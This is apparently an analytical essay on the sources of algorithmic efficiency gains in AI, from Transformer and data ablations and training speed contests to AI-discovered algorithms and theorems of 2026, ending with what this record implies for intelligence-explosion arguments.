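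A component looks more valuable when it is removed than it did when it was first added if developers have since tuned the rest of the system around it. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform much worse than it did in a Model T. The logarithms of the separate gains add up to 149% of the logarithm of the measured total gain.

### Gains that grow with scale

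Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference between 7.9-fold and 22,000-fold to scale-dependent efficiency gains, which grow with the amount of computation. They trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and fitted a curve to each architecture's results. With ten times more computation, the part of the loss that training can remove falls by about 19% for Transformers and 14% for LSTMs. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in its training computation. It was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a loss of 4.4, and the curves give about 77-fold for the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2017.

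Extending the curves to the scale of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. Replacing LSTMs with early Transformers accounts for 352-fold, and balancing model size and data as Chinchilla did for another 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total gain, and the Transformer alone makes up 72%. Everything else contributes 2.6-fold. The remaining 6.5-fold difference from Ho and colleagues' figure could come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, many small innovations, or errors in either estimate.

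The experiments directly support only a small part of this. The largest model had about 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs of a type from 2017. The 3,360-fold total comes from extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction would change the total to 485-fold or 35,860-fold, even with the curves held fixed at 10¹⁶ operations. An earlier version of the work gave 6,930-fold for the same period, a figure that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still quotes. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers spent as many years tuning them as they have Transformers.

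The main conclusion is more certain than the total, because Gundlach and colleagues saw the advantage grow within the range they measured. It may also explain why Ho and colleagues credited the Transformer with only a 7.2-fold gain, about 20% of algorithmic progress. They modeled the Transformer as lowering the loss by a fixed percentage and attributed any other improvement to the passage of time. If the Transformer's advantage grows with model size, they counted that growth as a series of new ideas.

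Even the rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same improvement, which doubles efficiency at every scale. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays constant relative to ordinary Transformers. For models trained with 10¹⁶ operations, the total efficiency gain is only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over a decade.

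### Where the main ideas came from

These measurements do not show whether the ideas came from theory. The papers that introduced the ideas are better evidence, but inventors may add a theoretical motivation after choosing a method by experiment, so the classifications in the table are judgements.

| Innovation | Main origin | Theory under the broad definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Experiment and hardware fit | No |
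| Chinchilla scaling (2022) | Experiment | No |
| Normalization (2015–2020) | Experiment | No |
| Adam (2014) | Theory and experiment | Borderline |
| Muon (2024) | Theory, experiment and hardware fit | Yes |
| Mixture of experts (2017) | Experiment and hardware fit | No |
| Hyperparameter transfer (2021) | Theory | Yes |

Under the narrow definition, every entry would be "no", because nobody has proved a better worst-case running time for training a language model.

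An LSTM reads text one token at a time, so a GPU cannot process the tokens of a sentence in parallel. The Transformer, developed by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google, replaced this step-by-step processing with attention, which Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio had added to translation networks in 2014. Its asymptotic complexity is worse for long texts, since attention takes n² steps for n tokens and an LSTM takes n. Vaswani and colleagues justified the design by its better translations and shorter training times. Their paper includes some mathematics, such as a short variance calculation that explains why the program should divide the attention scores by a constant, but no theorem that predicted the gain.

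LSTMs arguably owed more to theory. In 1991 Sepp Hochreiter analysed why the error signal in earlier networks tends to fade exponentially as it travels back through a sequence, and he and Jürgen Schmidhuber later designed the LSTM to prevent that.

Hoffmann and colleagues derived the Chinchilla scaling rule experimentally, by training more than 400 models and fitting curves to the results. It corrected an earlier rule that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had also derived from experiments. For ten times as much computation, Kaplan's rule makes the model 5.4 times as large and uses 1.9 times as much data, while Chinchilla's increases both about 3.2-fold. Later work traced Kaplan's error to the experimental setup, which used small test models, left some parameters out of the count, and fixed the length of the warm-up period at the start of training.

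Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization in 2015 and argued that it works by keeping the inputs to each layer from shifting during training. Their method matched a leading image network with one-fourteenth of the training. In 2018, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues added such shifts back in and the networks still trained well, so the explanation was probably wrong. The largest gain in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations came from moving normalization ahead of each layer's main computation. GPT-2 used this arrangement in 2019, a year before Ruibin Xiong and colleagues gave a theoretical explanation for why it helps.

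For each parameter, the Adam optimizer keeps a running average of recent gradients (the slopes that show which way to move it) and another of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so that parameters with small gradients also move. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba developed Adam by combining two older methods, AdaGrad and RMSProp. AdaGrad had proven guarantees for a simpler class of problems. Geoffrey Hinton had presented RMSProp in a lecture without a proof. Kingma and Ba also published a proof that Adam converges, but in 2018 Reddi, Kale and Kumar found an error in it and a simple problem on which Adam fails. Practitioners kept using Adam. Its success clearly did not depend on the proof, though the theory behind AdaGrad may have helped Kingma and Ba develop it.

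**Muon.** Keller Jordan and others developed Muon in 2024 for a public speed contest. It treats the update to each table of parameters as a matrix that stretches some directions much more than others, and it makes the stretches roughly equal. An exact calculation would be slow, so the program applies a polynomial five times:

x → 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

Five rounds bring stretches of 0.01 and 1 both to about 0.70, using only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do fast. The method descends from Shampoo, an optimizer with proven guarantees for simpler problems. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had shown that this kind of update is the direction of steepest descent when a step's size is measured by its largest stretch. Jordan chose the coefficients by tuning. Millidge (2025) observed in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that Muon was starting to displace AdamW, a variant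 of Adam. The size of the gain is disputed. Moonshot AI reported that Muon needed about half as much computation as AdamW, while a Stanford group that tuned both optimizers carefully found an advantage of at most 1.4 times, which fell to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts, so it can have more parameters without more computation per token. The idea dates from 1991. Noam Shazeer and colleagues made it work at large scale in 2017 by using batches large enough to run the chips efficiently and adding a penalty for uneven use of the experts. Gundlach and colleagues credit it with a 2-fold gain. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that estimated a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations and another that estimated a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. In both, the gain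 grows with scale. The studies disagree, but if either is right, 2-fold is too low.

Developers have to choose training settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Trying many values on a huge model is too expensive, so Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues derived a way to find good values on a small model and transfer them to a larger one. Each unit in a network adds up signals from n inputs, and after a training step the changes to its n weights tend to push the sum in the same direction. Doubling the network's width therefore doubles the change in the sum if the learning rate stays the same. To compensate, an optimizer like Adam needs a learning rate proportional to 1/n in most layers. Yang and colleagues worked out the full set of rules from the mathematics of infinitely wide networks, then tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter model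 by experimenting on one with 40 million.

This is the clearest example in the table of a gain from theory, but practitioners can get much of the benefit without using the theory. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, tried eight learning rates at each of eleven network widths, fitted a curve and used it to choose the remaining learning rates.

### A rough theory share

These judgements allow a rough estimate for the reconstructed 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer accounts for 72% of it, Chinchilla scaling for 16%, mixture of experts for about 9% and the smaller changes for about 3%. Among the smaller changes, rotary position encoding is the best candidate for a contribution from theory. It rotates the numbers representing each token by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that position affects the comparison of two tokens only through the distance between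 them. This is identifiable mathematics, and it accounts for about 1% of the total gain. SwiGLU is at the other extreme, because Shazeer introduced it without explaining why it works.

The reconstruction leaves out Adam because both the LSTM and the Transformer used a version of it. Adding Adam's 1.67-fold gain and crediting all of it to theory would raise theory's share to about 7%. A reasonable estimate of that share is therefore between 1% and 10% under the broad definition and zero under the narrow one.

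The estimate depends mostly on how the Transformer is classified. Counting it as theory would raise theory's share above 70%. The best argument for doing so is that it improved an exponent, which usually takes a theorem in other areas of computing. But nobody derived this exponent in advance; Gundlach and colleagues measured it. An engineer who wanted to make full use of a GPU had a good reason to try the Transformer without knowing any theorem about it.

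These shares also exclude how well an algorithm suits the hardware, because compute-equivalent gains are measured in operations, regardless of how fast a chip performs them. The 352-fold gain therefore includes nothing from FlashAttention or from the Transformer's parallelism, which was one of the main reasons for inventing it.

### Better data and post-training

Developers have also improved the text they train models on. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one public training recipe and one public text collection for each of several years between 2019 and 2025, then trained models with different combinations of recipe and text. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different texts aren't comparable. With 10¹⁹ training operations, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain, so data accounts for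 about two-thirds of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

The oldest collection of training text contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest drew on a much larger part of the web and filtered it with a classifier trained to predict which text would improve a model. This progress came from heuristics and large-scale testing, with hardly any theory.

As Patel and Han describe, the two kinds of gain are mostly independent in benchmark scores, but not in computation. If they were independent in computation, the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to 44-fold, but Patel and Han's direct comparison of the oldest combination with the newest gives about 15-fold over six years (1.57-fold a year). The separate gains therefore overstate the total, as they do in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations.

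Data may also matter less at larger scales. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, and Forethought cites a study in which filtering became less useful as computation grew, until it was better not to filter at all. Patel and Han think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, by preventing instability and memory problems that hardly affect small models.

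Some of the apparent gain from data comes from computation used on other models. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of the training computation. The 3% excludes the computation used to train the larger model.

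Developers also differ a lot in efficiency at any given time. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Progress shared by all developers made computation 7.5 times more efficient, as measured by a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Even after adjusting for date and developer, models at the 90th percentile used computation 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th. Among the top-scoring models, training computation grew about 5,000-fold, which explains most of their improvement. Whitfill's objection applies here too, because developers choose the amount of computation as well as the method.

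Almost all these estimates leave out most of post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a problem solver. Epoch AI cites one estimate that early reasoning models, which learned to work through problems at length before answering, improved as much on science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have with 10 times more initial training. Its own guess is that the efficiency of all training combined grows 10-fold per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Public data on the computation used in post-training are too sparse for a much better estimate.

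Post-training has a better claim to theory than most of the innovations in the table. Reasoning models learn largely by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct answers. A correct answer isn't a smooth function of the model's parameters, so developers can't simply calculate its slope. An identity that Ronald Williams published in 1992 gets around this:

slope of the expected reward = average of (reward × slope of ln p)

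Here p is the probability the model gave to the answer it produced. The program samples answers and makes the rewarded ones more likely, without needing to know how the reward works. This counts under the broad definition, because an engineer would struggle to justify the method without the identity. But the identity was known for decades before it helped language models, a delay similar to that of cutting planes in integer programming. Millidge suggests that reinforcement learning started to work once better data and larger scale had made models good enough to find some correct answers by themselves.

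### Training speed contests

Public contests record individual improvements much more closely than research papers do. In the NanoGPT speedrun, competitors race to train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text. The hardware and target stay the same, so every new record is algorithmic progress by definition. The record time fell from 45 minutes in 2024 to about 3 minutes by May 2025, and Wang (2026) reported 77.34 seconds in June 2026.

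*Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* counts 77 speed records between May 2024 and March 2026. METR (2026) sorted them by where the ideas came from. Together, the records made training 31 times faster. Ideas imported from elsewhere contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest a factor of 1.6. On a log scale, imported ideas account for 55% of the speedup and new inventions for 14%. Early records came mostly from architecture changes, while optimizers and low-level GPU code became more important later.

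*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists ten machine-learning changes that saved about 19 seconds in total and six engineering changes that saved about 9. The machine-learning changes include starting training examples at the beginning of documents, varying how much earlier text the model uses, and dropping part of the first layer. Another of the ten, Polar Express, replaces Muon's tuned polynomials with a sequence that its inventors proved to be the best possible in the worst case. It saved about one second of the 28, or 4%.

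Most of the speedup since 2024 came from doing fewer operations. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, used AI systems to estimate the number of operations behind each record in the contest and found that it fell nearly as fast as the running time. Engineering that makes the same operations run faster contributed fairly little, though it contributed more in a version of the contest with a bigger model.

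Cost comparisons over longer periods include cheaper hardware. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, who matched GPT-2's performance for about $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests a possible breakdown of this 600-fold saving: 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from optimizing the code and 8-fold from better data. Better data would then account for the largest share of the 100-fold software gain, 45% on a logarithmic scale. The breakdown is a guess, and its author admits having no experience training language models.

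The speedrun favours improvements that help within minutes on a small model, so a method that helps only at large scale can't set a record. Competitors also tune everything to one target, so some of their gains may not carry over to other models. Progress has also become expensive. In July, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

AI agents now enter these contests. In a version that allows changes only to the optimizer and a few related settings, Anthropic's Claude reached the target in 2,930 training steps, against the human record of 2,990. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Claude and OpenAI's Codex made about 10,000 runs in two weeks, using about 14,000 GPU-hours, and the best result was a 2% improvement.

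## Algorithms found by AI systems

AI systems now produce both faster code and new theorems about algorithms, so the practical value of each can be compared. The engineering results go back to 2025, while the most important theorems date from October and November 2026.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It uses language models to improve programs by repeated variation and selection. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the loop:

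1. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate program.
2. The system picks earlier programs from a database and gives them to a language model, which writes modified versions.
3. It compiles and runs each version, and the evaluator scores the result.
4. The best correct programs go into the database, and the loop starts again.

The system can evolve several separate populations and keep some programs because they differ in length or complexity, so that one early success does not displace all the others.

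The loop works only if a computer can calculate the score. A computer can easily measure running time or count the multiplications in a formula, but choosing the right score can still take a lot of human work. In the mathematical projects that *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes, experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI agents for science, lists data center scheduling, matrix multiplication code, circuit design and compiler output among AlphaEvolve's uses. Google DeepMind has published figures for several of them. A data center wastes capacity when a machine runs out of memory but still has idle processors, or the reverse. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for choosing which machine gets the next job, and it recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average.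 AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up the matrix multiplications used in training Gemini, Google's language model. This made the multiplication code 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%, which suggests that the code had taken up about 5% of the training time. AlphaEvolve also made an implementation of FlashAttention 32% faster.

AlphaEvolve's best-known theoretical result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Using Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49, and nobody had improved on that for complex matrices since 1969. AlphaEvolve used a language model to improve a numerical search program, and that program found the formula.

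Going from 49 to 48 multiplications saves 2%. For matrices with 4,096 rows, with recursion down to single numbers, the old method would need 13% more multiplications than the new one, but practical programs stop recursing after a few levels, so they save less. For matrices of real numbers, the complex arithmetic would add more work than the formula saves, though Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic soon found a version without complex numbers.

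Other developers have built similar open-source systems, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) names OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. A later system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. In August 2026 an AI-based optimizer from Google DeepMind lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication from 2.371339 to 2.371177, according to *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch. If the constant factors were equal, the lower exponent would make multiplying matrices with 4,096 rows 0.13% faster.

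### 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The standard method sorts the list, takes each number in turn, and searches for the other two using two pointers that start at opposite ends of the remaining numbers. In the list −7, −3, 1, 2, 5, 6, the other two numbers must add up to 7 when the first is −7. The outermost pair, −3 and 6, adds up to only 3, so the left pointer moves up to 1, and 1 + 6 = 7. Each search takes at most n moves, so the whole method takes O(n²) steps.

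The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network. For a network of n points, the Floyd–Warshall method checks every point as a possible stopover for every pair, which takes O(n³) steps.

Decades of work had sped up the standard algorithms for 3SUM and APSP only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. Under the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, no algorithm could lower the exponents. The main evidence for these hypotheses was that many people had tried and failed. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) points out that 3SUM has no counterpart to the theorem that every problem in NP reduces to SAT. Only about 15 to 20 problems were known to be equivalent to 3SUM.

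In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's Claude discovered the algorithm, and the two researchers then simplified, strengthened and extended it. They had tried similar approaches before without success. The algorithm works roughly like this:

1. Earlier researchers had shown how to turn both problems into a long list of questions about whether two sets share an element. They saw this as evidence that the set questions are hard. But the same conversion turns a fast way of answering the set questions into a fast algorithm for 3SUM and APSP.
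2. The program writes each set as a row of ones and zeros. The number of elements two sets share is then one entry in the product of two matrices, and the program needs only some of the entries.
3. Computing the wanted entries one by one repeats a lot of work, and computing the whole product wastes time on entries nobody asked for. The new algorithm follows a recursive method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, but skips every branch that no wanted entry needs.

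The saving depends on how much work the entries share. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026), which appeared nine days after the first paper, gives a version that makes this easier to see. Its rule computes p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ as the sum of six products minus a seventh. For a single entry, that takes seven multiplications instead of the two in the direct calculation. But only the seventh product is specific to one entry, while each of the other six is shared by k entries, where k is a number the designer chooses. If the program computes every entry, it averages 1 + 6/k multiplications per entry, or 1.07 when k is 81.

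### What an exponent of 1.9992 is worth

If the leading constants were equal, the speedup for 3SUM would be

n² / n^1.9992 = n^0.0008

For a billion numbers, the new 3SUM algorithm is about 1.7% faster. At a billion steps a second, the old method would take about 32 years, and the new one would finish six months sooner. A twofold speedup needs n = 2^1250, or about 10^376, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. For shortest paths, the gain is 0.7% at a million points and reaches a factor of two at about 10^602 points. A randomized 3SUM algorithm takes n^1.998 steps on average, which would save about 4% at a billion numbers.

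The constants differ greatly. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call them "enormous" and the algorithms "potentially impractical in their current form". Even if each step of the new 3SUM algorithm took just ten times as long as a step of the old one, the new algorithm would be faster only on inputs of more than 10^1250 numbers.

The basic matrix theorem in Alman and Vassilevska Williams applies only to matrices with at least 4¹⁸ rows, about 69 billion. The corresponding theorem in Karingula and Lovett requires at least 2⁴⁸⁶ rows, about 10¹⁴⁶, because they aimed for a simple proof and didn't try to optimize the numbers.

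For the new method to be practical, both its exponent and its constant would have to be much lower. If its constant equaled the older method's, it would need an exponent of about 1.967 to be twice as fast on a billion numbers. If its constant were 100 times larger, the exponent would have to drop below 1.78 just to match the older method's speed. Alman and Vassilevska Williams expect better exponents. They found slightly better ones with Claude's help, but left them out because the algorithms were much more complicated. They also say a practical method might avoid algebraic matrix multiplication, but they don't know whether such a method exists.

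The same algorithm lowers the exponents for many related problems, including comparing tree-shaped data such as RNA structures. For others, such as finding three points on a line among n points in the plane, it removes the main reason to think that no faster method exists, though it doesn't provide one. Removing that reason could matter more than the speedups, because the two conjectures may have discouraged researchers from looking for algorithms that do exist.

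### Logic problems below exponential time

Later in October, OpenAI released a proof that refutes the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the version of the satisfiability problem with three conditions per clause. It says that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero, where n is the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time, which is roughly

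2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

The fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every fixed c. But the fraction shrinks very slowly. With C = 1 and logarithms to base 2, the formula improves on trying all 2ⁿ combinations only when there are more than 65,536 variables or fewer than 16. The exponent falls to n/2 at 2^256 variables, and older methods for 3-SAT already have a smaller exponent than that.

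Some theorists have discussed whether a version of the algorithm could help solve logic problems in practice. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that it "will never beat CDCL", the clause-learning method in today's solvers. The formula strongly supports this prediction.

The proof also refutes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, because that hypothesis implies the weaker one. This affects Liu's count of algorithm families that have reached their lower bounds. The proof that sequence alignment needs about n² steps assumed the strong hypothesis, so it no longer shows that the O(n²) algorithm is optimal.

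### Linear programs

The number of arithmetic steps in Khachiyan's ellipsoid method depends partly on L, the number of bits needed to write down the linear program. In the workshop example, changing the profit on a train from $5 to $5.0000001 would leave the problem's shape almost unchanged but could add steps. A strongly polynomial algorithm has a limit on arithmetic steps that doesn't depend on L. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that linear programming has such an algorithm, a question that had been open for decades. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, lists the proof among several results on linear programming from the same day.

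The dependence on L rarely matters to people who use solvers. Commercial programs usually store each number in 64 bits and accept tiny violations of the constraints, so the digits can't grow without limit. Barrier methods also usually finish in a few dozen steps. A strongly polynomial algorithm could still be slow, since one that took n²⁰ steps would qualify. To be useful, the new algorithm would need a low exponent, a small constant and steps that handle sparse data well.

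OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, according to which any two corners of the region of permitted plans are connected by a reasonably short path along its edges. In some regions even the shortest path between two corners is too long, so no simplex method that visits only exact corners can be fast on every problem. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts considers the practical relevance limited. According to an AI system she consulted, the smallest counterexample in the proof has 10^(10^19) dimensions.

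Huiberts's more important reason is that real simplex programs don't follow the textbook path. One of their tricks is to change the constraints slightly before solving, and she and her colleagues had already shown that simplex runs in polynomial time with such changes. Together, the two results prove that the trick speeds up the method. This is another case in which theory explained something programmers were already doing.

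### Minimum spanning trees

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Kruskal's method from 1956 sorts the links by weight and adds them one at a time, skipping any that would close a loop. Sorting m links takes about m log m steps.

On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic algorithm that takes O(m) steps. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls the question "a huge open problem for decades". The three wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas, and that they verified, simplified and clarified them.

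The best earlier deterministic bound was already linear except for an extra factor α, the inverse of the Ackermann function. The Ackermann function grows so fast that α never exceeds 4 for any network a computer could store, so with equal constants the new bound is at most 4 times better. It is no better than the bound for a randomized linear-time algorithm from the 1990s.

The theorem also applies to an existing algorithm. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method that provably takes the smallest possible number of steps, up to a constant factor, but nobody knew what that number was. Khanna and his co-authors proved that O(m) comparisons between link costs are enough, which shows that the 2002 algorithm runs in linear time but doesn't make it any faster.

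The constant then improved quickly. The first explicit limit, by Eriksson, was 944 comparisons per link. *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Bosagh Zadeh, 2026) reduced this 162-fold, to 5.824, before the end of November. Kruskal's method, which sorts the links, needs about 18.5 comparisons per link for a million links, about three times the new limit. At 944 comparisons per link, the new approach would have beaten sorting only on networks of more than about 2^945 links.

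Comparisons are only part of the running time, however. Bosagh Zadeh's algorithm merges points in several rounds, stores the results of earlier comparisons and builds a complicated structure to rule out most of the remaining links. This bookkeeping could easily take longer than the comparisons it saves. The paper also proves that some networks need more than 1.641 comparisons per link, so further work can reduce the limit by at most another factor of 3.55.

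### Practical yield

| Result | Source of the gain | Size of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduling at Google | Heuristic | 0.7% of computing capacity |
| Dividing matrices for Gemini | Implementation and hardware fit | 23% faster code, 1% less training time |
| FlashAttention code | Implementation and hardware fit | 32% faster |
| 4-by-4 complex matrices | Theory | 2% fewer multiplications |
| 3SUM | Theory | 1.7% at a billion numbers, if constants were equal |
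| All-pairs shortest paths | Theory | 0.7% at a million points, if constants were equal |
| Spanning trees | Theory | At most 4× over the earlier deterministic bound, if constants were equal |

The engineering gains are measurements on real machines, while the theoretical gains are calculations that leave out overhead. For 3SUM and shortest paths, the theoretical improvements would surely cause a large slowdown in practice today. AI-assisted engineering has also produced much bigger gains than those in the table, such as the roughly tenfold saving in the factoring records of September 2026.

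AI systems have produced many theorems. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in one night in October, though its AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it tried. Fortnow wrote the next day that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had progressed more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades.

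The comparison is somewhat unfair to theory, because people chose the two sets of problems for different reasons. Google applied AlphaEvolve to code that runs constantly in its data centers, where even a 1% improvement is worth a lot of money. The theorists' questions were famous because they had been open for a long time, and most of them asked whether a bound was possible. An AI system told to find a provably better algorithm with a small constant might do much better. Google's figures may also overstate the gains from engineering, since companies have little reason to publish projects that saved nothing.

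Theory can also help less where heuristics already work. SAT solvers and optimization software handle many problems whose worst cases seem intractable. Fortnow asks what people could do with a fast algorithm for every NP problem, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means. He overstates the case a little, since many integer programs remain out of reach.

### Whether weak first proofs improve

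One reply is that first proofs often give impractical methods, which later researchers make practical. An example is fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Craig Gentry described the first scheme in 2009. Each operation adds noise to the encrypted data, so the program must refresh the data periodically. In a 2011 implementation by Gentry and Shai Halevi, one refresh took up to half an hour. By 2016, a refresh took less than a tenth of a second in a scheme by Ilaria Chillotti and colleagues. That is at least 18,000 times faster, although the two refreshes don't do quite the same thing. Much of that gain came from new mathematics rather than better code for Gentry's original scheme. People now use AlphaEvolve to tune this kind of encryption for Google's AI chips.

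Matrix multiplication is the opposite case, because the many reductions in the exponent since 1990 have produced only galactic methods, which are faster only for matrices too large to occur in practice. OpenAI reached an exponent of 2.25 in October, and in late November it proved that programs using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division can't go lower. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) gives the minimum as n^2.25/2 multiplications and divisions. For matrices with 4,096 rows, that is 67 million, about 200 times fewer than Strassen's method uses with full recursion. The limit therefore leaves plenty of room for better algorithms at practical sizes, but they would need a smaller constant, which three decades of work on the exponent did not produce.

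The new 3SUM algorithm looks more like the second case, because it comes from the same family of matrix methods and its advantage appears only after many levels of recursion on huge matrices. The spanning-tree result looks more like the first, since its constant fell by a factor of 162 within about a week.

Past delays may be a poor guide to how long such improvements will take now that AI systems do much of the work. Gasarch joked that "a long time" without progress on a problem might now mean 23 or 35 days. But early follow-up work has not always aimed for faster algorithms. Karingula and Lovett accepted worse exponents for a simpler proof, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali also chose simplicity over the best bound in their versions of the satisfiability result.

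In early December 2026, the 3SUM paper was two months old and the linear programming and spanning-tree results were less than two weeks old. About thirty years passed before commercial solvers made full use of cutting planes, so the lack of a practical gain from these theorems so far is weak evidence about their eventual value.

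## What the record implies for an intelligence explosion

The claim that automated theorists would set off an intelligence explosion rests on three premises:

1. AI systems can discover new theoretical results about algorithms.
2. Those results make AI itself more efficient, so the same chips do more or better work.
3. More efficient AI discovers the next results faster.

The feedback also has to be stronger than diminishing returns. If one round of discoveries doubles the available research effort but the next round requires three times as much effort as the last, progress slows even though all three premises are true.

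The AI theorems of autumn 2026 largely settle the first premise. The third is plausible, because a company that halves the computation its model needs can run twice as many copies. The historical record matters most for the second premise, where it counts against the argument: theory probably contributed only 1 to 10% of the reconstructed efficiency gain in training language models.

### Versions of the argument

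In the classic version of the argument, from 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines" and that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. He did not say in that passage whether the better designs would come from theorems, experiments or programming.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, turned Good's claim into a question about returns. If an AI spends its thinking on improving its own hardware and algorithms, how much extra thinking does it get back? He compares this to a nuclear reactor, where k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, and describes three cases:

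- **k below 1.** Most interesting problems need exponentially more computation for each further gain, so an amount of work w improves the AI only by log w. Reinvesting the gain then achieves almost nothing. With w at a million and logarithms to base 10, the gain is 6 in the first round and 6.000003 in the second.
- **k slightly above 1.** The world economy has long grown roughly exponentially by reinvesting what it discovers, and AI would gradually speed this up. Yudkowsky attributes this view to Hanson.
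- **k well above 1.** Human evolution did not need exponentially more time for each big step in intelligence, and humans have never been able to rewrite their own brains. An AI that can do so should improve much faster than people ever have.

Of the three, the case for k below 1 relies most on theoretical computer science. Logic and optimization solvers are evidence against it, because they solve many large problems that worst-case analysis suggests are intractable. Chess fits it better, because each doubling of speed adds a constant or falling number of rating points.

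Hanson and Yudkowsky had already debated the subject in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights could let one project pull far ahead of the rest, while Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements spread over many groups. Grace's survey of six domains grew out of this discussion. MIRI, where Yudkowsky worked, collected the data to help answer the questions in his paper, according to its announcement, *"Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" Released*.

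Each of them can find support in the record. The Transformer accounts for most of the reconstructed gain in language models, and the number field sieve for most of the gain in factoring at record sizes. But logic solvers since 2005 and the entries in the NanoGPT contest have improved mostly through small changes. The Transformer was a big insight but not a theoretical result, so Yudkowsky could be right about insights even if theorems matter little.

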